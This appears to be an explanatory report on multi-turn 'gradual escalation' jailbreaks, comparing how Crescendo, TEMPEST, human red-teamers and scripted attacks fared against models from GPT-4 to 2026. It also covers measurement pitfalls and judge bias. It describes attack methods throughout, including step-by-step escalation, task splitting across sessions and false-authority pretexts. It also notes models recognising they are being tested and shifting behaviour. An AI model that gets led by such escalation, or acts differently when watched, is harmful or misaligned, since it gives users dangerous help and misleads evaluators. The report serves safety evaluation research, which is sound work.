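# Have newer AI models become harder to lead astray step by step? Gradual escalation from GPT-4 to 2026

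## Gradual escalation and how resistance to it is measured

Gradual escalation is a way to get an AI model to produce something it would refuse if asked outright. The user begins with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, each of which looks acceptable after the last. The targets are chat systems built on large language models, which write each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far. Researchers measure resistance by steering many conversations this way, by hand or with a second model, and counting how many produce harmful output. The count depends a good deal on who steers the conversations, how many attempts they get, and who decides what counts as harmful.

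After its initial training on text, a language model has no settled tendency to refuse anything. Developers add that tendency later. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, outlines the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, collects comparisons between pairs of answers, trains a second model to score answers by predicting which ones people prefer, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Other methods skip the second model or have a model write some of the comparisons using a set of written principles. The model learns a tendency to refuse, and the range of situations it covers depends on the examples and on how well the score reflects what the developer wanted.

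A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help that its safety training should make it withhold. A single-turn test consists of one message and one reply. In a multi-turn test, the user can send more messages and adapt them to the model's replies, which gradual escalation requires.

### How a conversation drifts

Suppose a homework tutor is told never to write a pupil's essay. A pupil asks for the main causes of the fall of the western Roman Empire, then which of them historians consider most important, then a sensible order for discussing them. The tutor answers, as any tutor would. The pupil then asks for a sentence or two on each cause to get started, a little more on the second, something to link the parts, and finally whether the opening could be stronger. Once the tutor has helped with these too, the pupil has an essay without ever having asked for one. A colleague who saw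 only the last message would find a request to improve an opening.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, represents the model's reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *M* is the model, *q*ₜ is the latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation before it. A check that looks only at *q*ₜ misses most of the evidence in an escalating conversation, because that evidence is in the history. The history also includes the model's own replies, which influence its next one. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), which describes the best-known escalation attack, compares this effect to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small request agree more readily to a larger one.

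A language model could notice the drift, since it has the whole conversation available at every turn. But according to Zhang and colleagues, many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message. They also point out that the attack relies on the ability that makes these models useful in conversation, which is gathering context and acting on it. A more capable model has more of this ability, which could make it better at recognizing the user's goal or more likely to help the user reach it.

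*MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn attacks, reports that prompts which look benign alone become effective jailbreaks inside a dialogue. This is some direct evidence that history matters, but the single-turn comparison relies on one particular prompt generator, so the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results partly reflects how good that generator is. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) lists defences that reason over the accumulated dialogue, carry information from turn to turn, or add up signs of risk as they appear. It also describes an attack that rewrites a multi-turn dialogue as a single prompt. Where such a rewrite succeeds, the separate turns were not essential to the final result, though they may have helped the attacker find the wording.

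Several other methods can take many messages but don't rely on drift. An attacker can repeat a request, because chat systems usually choose their words partly at random and may answer on the tenth try what they refused on the first nine. Role-play presents the request as part of a fiction or through a persona, and can do so in the opening message. An attacker can also split a task into pieces that are each acceptable, so that the model completes them separately and someone other than the model combines the results.

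Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a clear case of splitting. Testers from the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. In ten sessions, they broke the job into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and never showed the model the target or the aim. Six sessions produced no working attack. The other four produced one, but only with help from a second, weaker model. In one of those four, the testers had spread the components over fresh conversations. Better resistance to escalation would do little against this method, because no single conversation has a direction for the model to detect.

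Practical attacks combine these elements. An automated attacker may escalate for five turns, get a refusal, then go back two turns and rephrase. If that fails, it may start again under a new persona.

### Two ways of keeping score

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is generally the share of harmful goals listed in a benchmark that an attack achieves within the permitted number of tries. A lower rate is safer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use 159 goals from a public collection called HarmBench, so their ASR is the percentage of those 159 that an attack achieved. A judge, or grader, decides whether an attack obtained the harmful content. The judge may be a person but is more often another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because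 the rate generally counts goals rather than individual attacks.

Anthropic instead reports an appropriate response rate, the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a higher rate is safer. The company's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a language model plays that user, writing the next message at each turn. In the tests of Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user. A suite on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) had sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. Graders apply a different rubric in each area of risk, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas.

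Subtracting an appropriate response rate from 100 does not give an attack success rate (ASR). The influence suite counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as a failure, but an ASR judge may count an attack as successful only if it achieves the complete goal. The suite's simulated user also follows a specification through one conversation, while an attack built to maximise ASR may restart until an attempt succeeds.

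### What repetition does to a success rate

If each try has a 5% chance of success and no try affects another, ten tries all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. In general, with a chance *p* per try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
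| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The model is the same in every column. Published comparisons have gone wrong by allowing one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and 31% for an older attack. The new attack could use the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one had a single reply. With a 1% chance of success per try, a request succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

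They also tried repetition without any attack. They sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, with word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The absolute figures mean little, because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were too mild to count as harmful under any sensible policy, but repetition alone still came close to the best jailbreak's score.

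The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true in practice. For example, two models could both give way on 5% of single tries, and a single-try test could not tell them apart. If the first has a 5% chance of giving way on any request, ten tries raise that chance to 40%. If the second always gives way on one request in twenty and never on the rest, ten tries leave its rate at 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own data, where more random settings left the average single-try rate near 20% but spread the chance of success over more requests, so the rate over many tries rose. The formula also doesn't fit an attacker who learns from each refusal, because later tries are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

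### Safeguards in the model and around it

Refusals trained into a model are model-level safeguards. Developers also add system-level safeguards: a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), classifiers that scan messages or replies, and monitoring of use. Ordinary users encounter all of these safeguards, but a researcher who connects through the programming interface, or API, may encounter only some.

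Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show the split clearly because the two models in each pair share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the first pair launched, queries to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics were sent to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This protection did not involve retraining Fable, and it would not apply to anyone who reached the underlying model directly.

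A system prompt can raise scores substantially. In the multi-turn child safety test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured an appropriate response rate of 84%, give or take 6 points, on the API without a system prompt, and 100% on its consumer site claude.ai with one. Both runs left out the additional classifiers and monitoring used in production. Anthropic reported a change in the same direction for Claude Opus 5. The 16-point gain is larger than many differences between successive models, so a comparison that tests an old model without a system prompt and a new one on its consumer site could show improvement even if training had changed nothing.

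### The generations compared

This report compares models from GPT-4 to those of late 2026. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, arrived during this period. In many products, the user can switch reasoning on or off.

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. The attacks of 2023 and 2024 mostly target it and its contemporaries, among them Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3, Google's first Gemini models and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.
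- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models.
- 2025: Reasoning spreads to the main product lines. OpenAI's GPT-5 appears in August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November.
- First half of 2026: Anthropic publishes the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow on 9 June.
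- Second half of 2026: Claude Opus 5 appears on 24 July and Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The latest pair dates from 9 November, the day of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Users can no longer always turn reasoning off in the models at the end of this list. Fable 5.1 is available only with thinking switched on, so no one outside Anthropic can test how it would behave without thinking.

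### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Ulurmak and Kurban decline to compare these generations using the success rates published in 2024 and 2026. The multi-turn studies in their survey differ in the harmful behaviours they ask for, the turn limit, the version of the target, the judge and the stopping rule, and any of these could explain a difference between two rates. They argue that a usable report would also disclose whether the conversation starts afresh between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a harmful task.

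Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of two of these factors. They ran five published attacks under generous limits, with up to 50 exchanges, and again under tight ones, with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Under the generous limits, one method, Chain of Attack, reached 92.5% of its goals on GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, and 81.1% on GPT-5. Under the tight limits, the figures were 80.5% and 45.9%. With the same attack and the same judge, GPT-5 therefore looks 11 points safer under the generous limits and 35 points safer under the tight ones. Reports of a gap between generations need to state the limits used, because a persistent attacker can overcome most of the advantage that a newer model shows under tight limits.

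Changing the judge moved the results even further. An attack called Foot-In-The-Door scored 71.1% on GPT-5 with its own judge and 12.0% when three judges had to agree. Such a gap matters more because a judge's error rates differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give way half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the models are equally safe.

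This is a risk when comparing generations, because the way models refuse changes. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request, in a reply meant to reduce harm, and then gave closely related practical detail. A strict grader would fail that reply, a lenient one would pass it, and a judge that looks for a curt apology may misclassify it.

The model's configuration and the attacker's strength need the same care. The configuration includes the exact version, the system prompt, the randomness setting, any tools, and whether reasoning is on. Many automated attacks use a language model to write the messages, and Zhang and colleagues found that how an attack generates its messages accounted for more of the variation in success than its rules for rephrasing or restarting. If a team repeats a 2024 attack in 2026 with a 2026 model writing the messages, both the attacker and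 the target have improved, so the team cannot tell from the result how much the target improved.

Reusing a published attack has a drawback, though, because a developer can train against it, and a new model may then resist that attack and little else. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore ask testers to add attacks the developer has not seen, and attackers who adapt to the new defence, to the repeatable test. Repeating the old attack shows whether a known weakness has been fixed. An adaptive attacker can show whether others remain, but the results are harder to compare across years because the attack changes with each target.

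Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is even harder to hold constant. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects Anthropic's figures from audits of its models' behaviour. Researchers examined each model's internals for signs that it thought it was being tested and let this influence a choice. A judge model found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The audits were not escalation tests, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Some of a later model's better score could come from recognising that the user is simulated, and that part of the improvement would not benefit real users.

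## Results from the GPT-4 era: Crescendo and human red-teamers

The early figures cited most in later work on multi-turn attacks come from two 2024 studies. In one, Microsoft researchers escalated conversations with the leading chat models of the time, first by hand and then with an automated tool. In the other, the data company Scale AI asked professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to try to break models that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks.

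### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced an attack they named Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, more than a year after first posting it. Crescendo escalates by asking the model to develop, combine or restyle what it has just written. The messages are in ordinary English and refer back to the model's replies instead of naming the forbidden content, as a cruder attack would.

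The team measured the effect of earlier turns on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose word probabilities they could read. They used a three-message conversation that ended in a paragraph containing a swear word, and estimated compliance by the probability that the reply began with "Sure". The last message had a 99.9% chance of success after the full conversation and a 17.3% chance without the opening message. The chance fell below 1% when the last message named the kind of word to use instead of referring back to it. This is one mild example and a rough proxy, but it isolates the effect of the history, unlike an overall success rate.

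The manual tests covered ten tasks on six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B. The team made up to four attempts per task. After a refusal, they edited the message and sent it again, or restarted the chat if the interface did not allow editing. Their results table records success in all 60 pairings of task and model except Gemini Ultra on a drug recipe. The paper's introduction describes Claude 2 as totally resistant to writing a sex scene, but the table records that pairing as a success. On two tasks, Gemini Pro complied but a filter in Google's chat service caught the output. The team confirmed those successes through the API, where the filter did not apply.

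The automated version, Crescendomation, used GPT-4 to write each message based on the target's last reply. A conversation could last up to ten turns. When the target refused, the tool deleted the exchange from the target's history and rephrased the message, up to ten times. GPT-4 also judged the replies. It sometimes acknowledged that a reply completed the task but did not mark it as a success because the content was harmful, so the team added a second GPT-4 judge to overturn such verdicts. People checked only the highest-scoring replies.

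In the main experiment, the team ran the tool ten times on each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and compared it with four other attacks.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
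| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works. A many-shot jailbreak fills one long prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and the Contextual Interaction Attack leads up to its request with a series of questions. Chain of Attack has the same figure in both columns because the team ran it with its default settings and did not repeat it ten times.

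The commonly quoted 98% means that the attack succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten runs. On average, a little more than half of the runs against GPT-4 succeeded. The ten-run figure is also a poor measure of improvement, because it might change very little even if a later model halved the success rate per run. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, an attack with a 56% chance of success per run would succeed at least once on nearly every task in ten runs, and one with a 28% chance would still do so on 96% of them.

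A further test on GPT-4 used 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks. The tool succeeded in 63.2% of attempts on average, and at least once on 91 of the tasks. The researchers then succeeded manually on the remaining nine, so the technique could work even where the tool had failed.

The team tested a wider set of models on 15 tasks of its own. Over ten runs per task, the attack succeeded at least once on all 15 against GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on 14 against GPT-3.5 and on 13 against Llama 2 70B. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 generally refused more often, and the attack's success rates against them were somewhat lower. The researchers were surprised to find that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 7-billion version resisted about equally well. This is weak evidence on whether more capable models resist better, since both come from one family and neither was among the most capable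 of its day.

Two existing defences, which wrap every user message in a reminder to behave responsibly or to put safety first, made GPT-4 harder to break on some of the more difficult tasks, such as getting a recipe for a toxin. They made little difference on the political misinformation tasks. Allowing the tool more turns and more rephrasing partly offset the defences' effect.

### Professional red-teamers against hardened models

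In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked whether defences that had nearly eliminated automated single-turn attacks would also stop human attackers in a normal chat. Most of their red-teamers had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. At least six red-teamers attacked each defence.

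The red-teamers saw only a chat window. Each had 30 minutes per harmful behaviour, and up to three people could try the same one, each starting from scratch. A jailbreak counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, so the reported human success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

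The four targets were all versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The first used circuit breakers (RR), which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content and often turn the reply into gibberish. The second used latent adversarial training (LAT), which teaches a model to stay safe while researchers perturb its internal activity. The third used DERTA, which trains a model to break off and refuse even when well into a harmful answer. The fourth, CYGNET, was a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that also used circuit breakers. The team tested 240 HarmBench behaviours and compared the human results with those of six automated single-turn attacks, individually and combined. The combined figure counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

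| Defence | Human red-teamers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' test) | 0% (developers' test) |

The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure because the system prompts may have differed. Even so, CYGNET looked stronger than RR in automated tests, but people broke it more often than RR. A successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

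The defences also caused problems for ordinary users. Several red-teamers complained that the models refused harmless questions, and one said they would look for another product.

In a separate experiment, the team attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, in this case training meant to remove its knowledge of biological hazards. The red-teamers had 240 hours in total and no limit per question. On 43 test questions, their rate of recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

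The human red-teamers could use any tactic they liked, so these figures don't measure the success rate of gradual escalation alone. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but escalation through harmless-looking steps is just one of the study's seven groups of tactics. Others hide the request in odd symbols or place it in a fictional story.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from the effect of extra turns, since the people had both. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting people to a single turn in future work. They could not include Crescendo because its code was not yet public.

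In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran automated Crescendo against the same RR model, with ten objectives and 20 attacks on each. It succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the undefended Llama 3. The developers of circuit breakers had measured an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. Automated Crescendo did about as well as Scale AI's professionals, who succeeded 51.7% of the time, which suggests that using several turns mattered more than having a human attacker. The closeness of the two results is partly luck, though, because the studies used different tasks and counted success differently.

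### Why single-turn training left the gap

Li and colleagues trace the weakness to the training examples. Developers often teach refusal with short, single-turn conversations, and some defences add training against single-turn attacks. A model trained this way has seen few cases in which the harm builds up across a dialogue. DERTA was meant to make refusal depend less on the opening words of a reply, but human red-teamers still succeeded against it more often than against the other three defences.

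To find the cause, Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded Llama 3's internal activity on thousands of harmless and harmful single-turn exchanges and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful replies from successful Crescendo conversations and fed each one back to the model unchanged, with varying amounts of the preceding dialogue. When more of the dialogue was included, the classifier marked fewer of the reply's words as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn. Circuit breakers depend on the model's internal activity looking harmful, so they had little to detect.

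The result was almost the same when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. The model apparently gave no special weight to words it had written itself, so the accumulated text misled it, not the back-and-forth itself. The analysis covers only five successful Crescendo attacks on one small model, so it can't show how failed attacks differ.

Filters outside the model had the same weakness. In a post from April 2024, Microsoft explained that its prompt filter had missed Crescendo because no single message was a threat. The company changed the filter to read the whole conversation. Giving the longer text to its existing detectors, with no other improvement, significantly reduced the attack's success, although the post gives no figure. Companies could therefore close part of the 2024 gap without retraining a model. Russinovich and Salem had also notified OpenAI,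 Google, Meta and Anthropic three months before publication. A later test of "GPT-4" through a commercial service may therefore have faced different safeguards from those in the original study.

### How solid the starting point is

The 15 tasks that Russinovich and colleagues wrote themselves range from a recipe for botulinum toxin to a profane rant about inflation. Only three ask for instructions for making a weapon, poison or illegal drug. The milder tasks inflate the totals, since all the models complied easily on subjects such as climate denial and a politician's supposed mental decline. In 13 of the 75 pairings of model and task, the fewest turns needed for a success was one, which means the tool's opening message was enough without any escalation. The AdvBench tasks are more uniformly serious, but there are only 50 of them, so each one moves the any-run figure by two points.

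The judging is another weakness. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on automated attacks and found that it missed no harmful replies in their sample, but often counted partial answers, or harmful text unrelated to the request, as successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their model judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out the five attacks they studied in depth by hand. In the Crescendo paper, GPT-4 wrote the attacks, judged the results and was one of the targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to favour their own output when judging, and another team's finding that a GPT-4 judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one. Small differences between GPT-4, Gemini and Claude in the Crescendo paper therefore deserve little weight.

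*Tempest* (2025), a paper on a rival method, lists Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 as 31.7% for one attempt and 70.9% for ten, much lower than the 56.2% and 98% in the original paper. The tasks came from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench, and each attempt used about six messages. Both papers tested the same generation of model, so a similar drop between a 2024 paper and a 2026 one would not by itself show that models had improved.

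The 56.2% average on GPT-4 is the most useful figure for later comparison, provided that a new test keeps the same AdvBench tasks, turn limit, rephrasing allowance and judge. The tool is public, so other teams can repeat the procedure, but they usually change some of it. For example, *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests open reasoning models on ten of the original tasks, with GPT-4o as the attacker and a limit of eight turns. The average is also not comparable with the range of 7.89% to 88.30% that *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports for 15 closed models, because that range pools several multi-turn strategies.

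Replaying saved conversations is a less reliable way to test a newer model than rerunning the tool. When Russinovich and colleagues sent questions that had worked on one model to another, most tasks still succeeded, but less often than with questions written for the second model, and the hardest almost never did. Scale AI published the user messages from 537 successful human jailbreaks, which makes this kind of replay easy. A 2026 model that resists these messages may be safer, or it may have given an early reply that the next saved message doesn't fit.

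## Repeating one attack on later models

Running a single attack on several models keeps the harmful requests, the limits and the judge the same for every target. A benchmark that changes between releases doesn't offer this consistency. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous release. It warns against treating the drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had changed.

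### TEMPEST on ten newer models

TEMPEST, the rival to Crescendo introduced in *Tempest*, holds several conversations with the target at once, as branches of a tree. One model writes the attacker's messages and another scores each reply for harm from 1 to 10. The search drops branches with low scores and extends the rest. When the target resists, the attacker switches between seven tactics, including gradual escalation, fiction, research pretexts and false claims of authority. *Tempest* reports success on 97% of requests to GPT-4, 100% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% to Llama 3.1 70B.

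In December 2025, Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an adapted version of the published code on ten models from eight developers. The study reports 1,000 harmful behaviours, but these are 100 requests put to each model. The requests come from JailbreakBench, the set used in the original paper. The attack could use up to six branches of up to five turns for each request. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and only a score of 10 counted as a success.

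| Model | Developer | Parameters | Success rate | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion | 100% | 893 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 357 billion | 99% | 7,624 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 99% | 2,619 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 671 billion | 96% | 10,325 |
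| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | 73% | 24,301 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 55% | 13,063 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 |

The last column shows the total number of calls to the attacker, the target and the judge over all 100 requests. Attacking GPT-OSS 20B took 27 times as many calls as attacking Mistral Large 3, so an attack can require many more calls and still succeed most of the time.

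The attack succeeded against six of the ten models about as often as against the three original targets. Young concluded that developers had not fixed the underlying weakness in the eight months since the original paper. The attack clearly still worked on new models, but it is harder to tell whether any one developer's models had improved, because the study includes no older and newer model from the same line, and no closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest comparison is between GPT-4, at 97% in the original paper, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, at 73% and 78%. But the GPT-OSS models are not successors to GPT-4, and the original paper used GPT-4 as the attacker, while Young used DeepSeek V3.1. A stronger attacker could have hidden some improvement in the targets.

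Model size did not explain the spread in success rates. The attack succeeded every time on both the smallest model and one of the largest, and Young found a rank correlation of −0.12 between parameter count and success rate, indistinguishable from zero. With only ten models, though, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to capability when comparing models from different developers.

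Young attributes the spread to differences in safety training between developers. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the developer's effect from the model's, because six of the eight developers have only one model in it. The two OpenAI models scored within five points of each other, which fits the explanation. The two Moonshot models differ by 55 points, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers, almost as much as the spread across the whole table.

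The results for the weakest models have little to do with escalation. Successful attacks took an average of 1.0 turns on Mistral Large 3 and 1.1 on Gemma 3, so nearly all of them worked with the opening message. The attacker had to search longer on the more resistant models, but could use any of the seven tactics. The high success rates therefore show that a persistent attacker with several tactics usually succeeds, but not how often small steps alone would work.

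The judge, DeepSeek, may also have inflated the rates somewhat. Young compared its verdicts on 500 conversations with those of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the two agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek alone called 74 conversations harmful, and Llama Guard alone called 32 harmful, a net difference of about 8 percentage points. Correcting the rates by that amount would not close the gap between the six weakest models and the rest.

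### Similar weaknesses across versions

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) followed model families more closely. It extended Chain of Attack with five styles of conversation: technical teaching, personal stories, hypothetical scenarios, requests for information and problem-solving. It tested twelve models, trying each style once on 300 harmful goals, 30 in each of ten categories. This gave each model 50 success rates, one for each combination of style and category.

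Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly identical profiles, with correlations above 0.9 for most combinations. Their success rates were also similar. The most effective single style succeeded on 70.7%, 76.7% and 71.3% of goals respectively, and at least one of the five styles succeeded on 97% to 98%. The two GPT models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, also resembled each other, with correlations around 0.9. Nihal and colleagues suggest that models from one developer inherit the same gaps because they share safety data and training methods.

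Some of the similarity could come from the attack itself, because a category that is easy to attack on any model will raise the correlation between any two models, related or not. The profiles were also less stable than the correlations imply. The most effective style was different for each of the three Gemini models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it was technical teaching, which had been among the least effective styles in a separate test on 50 especially toxic goals. The similar overall rates are firmer evidence that Google's models had improved little against this attack, but all three versions predate Google's main reasoning models.

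Llama became easier to attack between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The best single style succeeded on 66.3% of goals with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 59.0% with the 13-billion version, but on 76.2% with the 8-billion Llama 3.1. Zhang and colleagues found little change from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Crescendo succeeded on 68.6% of goals with Llama 3 70B, and on 64.8% and 63.5% with the two Llama 4 models they tested.

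By contrast, *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreaks on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that success rates fell with later releases, most clearly within a single family. It counted only concrete and complete answers to the original request as successes, and some attacks scored far below their published rates. The stricter judge and different set of attacks could explain the disagreement over Llama. The paper also reports that small models sometimes looked safer because they could not follow an attack's complicated instructions. This could hide progress, since a more capable successor may follow those instructions even if its safety training is better.

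### The same request with and without its history

None of these studies isolates the effect of the conversation. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) came closer by sending seven models from three families a full five-message script and, separately, its last message alone. GPT-5 filled in the scripts for 1,000 illegal activities and 500 kinds of offensive content. Each script begins with harmless questions and builds up an innocent-sounding reason for the final request.

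| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Illegal activities, last message only | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, last message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
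| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o when the history was included, almost entirely because the history had less effect. The earlier messages added 32 points to GPT-4o's rate but only 15 to GPT-5's, while the two models responded similarly to the last message alone. The effect of the history also fell between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, from 33 points to 12.5. However, GPT-5 mini complied with the last message alone far more often than GPT-4o mini did, which offset much of its improvement.

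The offensive content results do not show the same progress. GPT-5's rate with history was almost 19 points higher than GPT-4o's. Most of these requests succeeded on the GPT models even without history, so they test what a model refuses more than whether a conversation can change that. With history, the averages over both categories were similar, at 62.7% for GPT-4o and 64.3% for GPT-5, because GPT-5 did worse on offensive content but better in the other category.

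Resistance varied much more between developers than between generations. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, resisted far better than GPT-5, released in August 2025. But a fixed script is easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. Nihal and colleagues broke Claude 3 Haiku on 36.7% of their goals with their most effective attack style, and on 75% with at least one of their five styles. The goals and judges differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the near-zero figures for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash reflect this particular script more than the models' resistance to multi-turn attacks in general.

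Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence they call pretext stripping, in which a safety system checks the final message again without the conversation before it. Their results suggest that this would help GPT-4o mini on illegal activities, where the final message almost never worked when sent alone. It would help much less with offensive content, and it would be a poor defence against Crescendo, whose last message can refer to earlier replies without naming anything harmful.

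### Saved conversations on newer targets

*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 prepared conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. It tests them on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three small open models. It also replays the multi-turn conversations from Scale AI's 2024 collection of successful human jailbreaks, which is a rare test of the same messages on later models.

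| Saved conversations, one try | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Human jailbreaks from 2024, judged by Llama Guard | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Human jailbreaks from 2024, judged by GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 67.8% |
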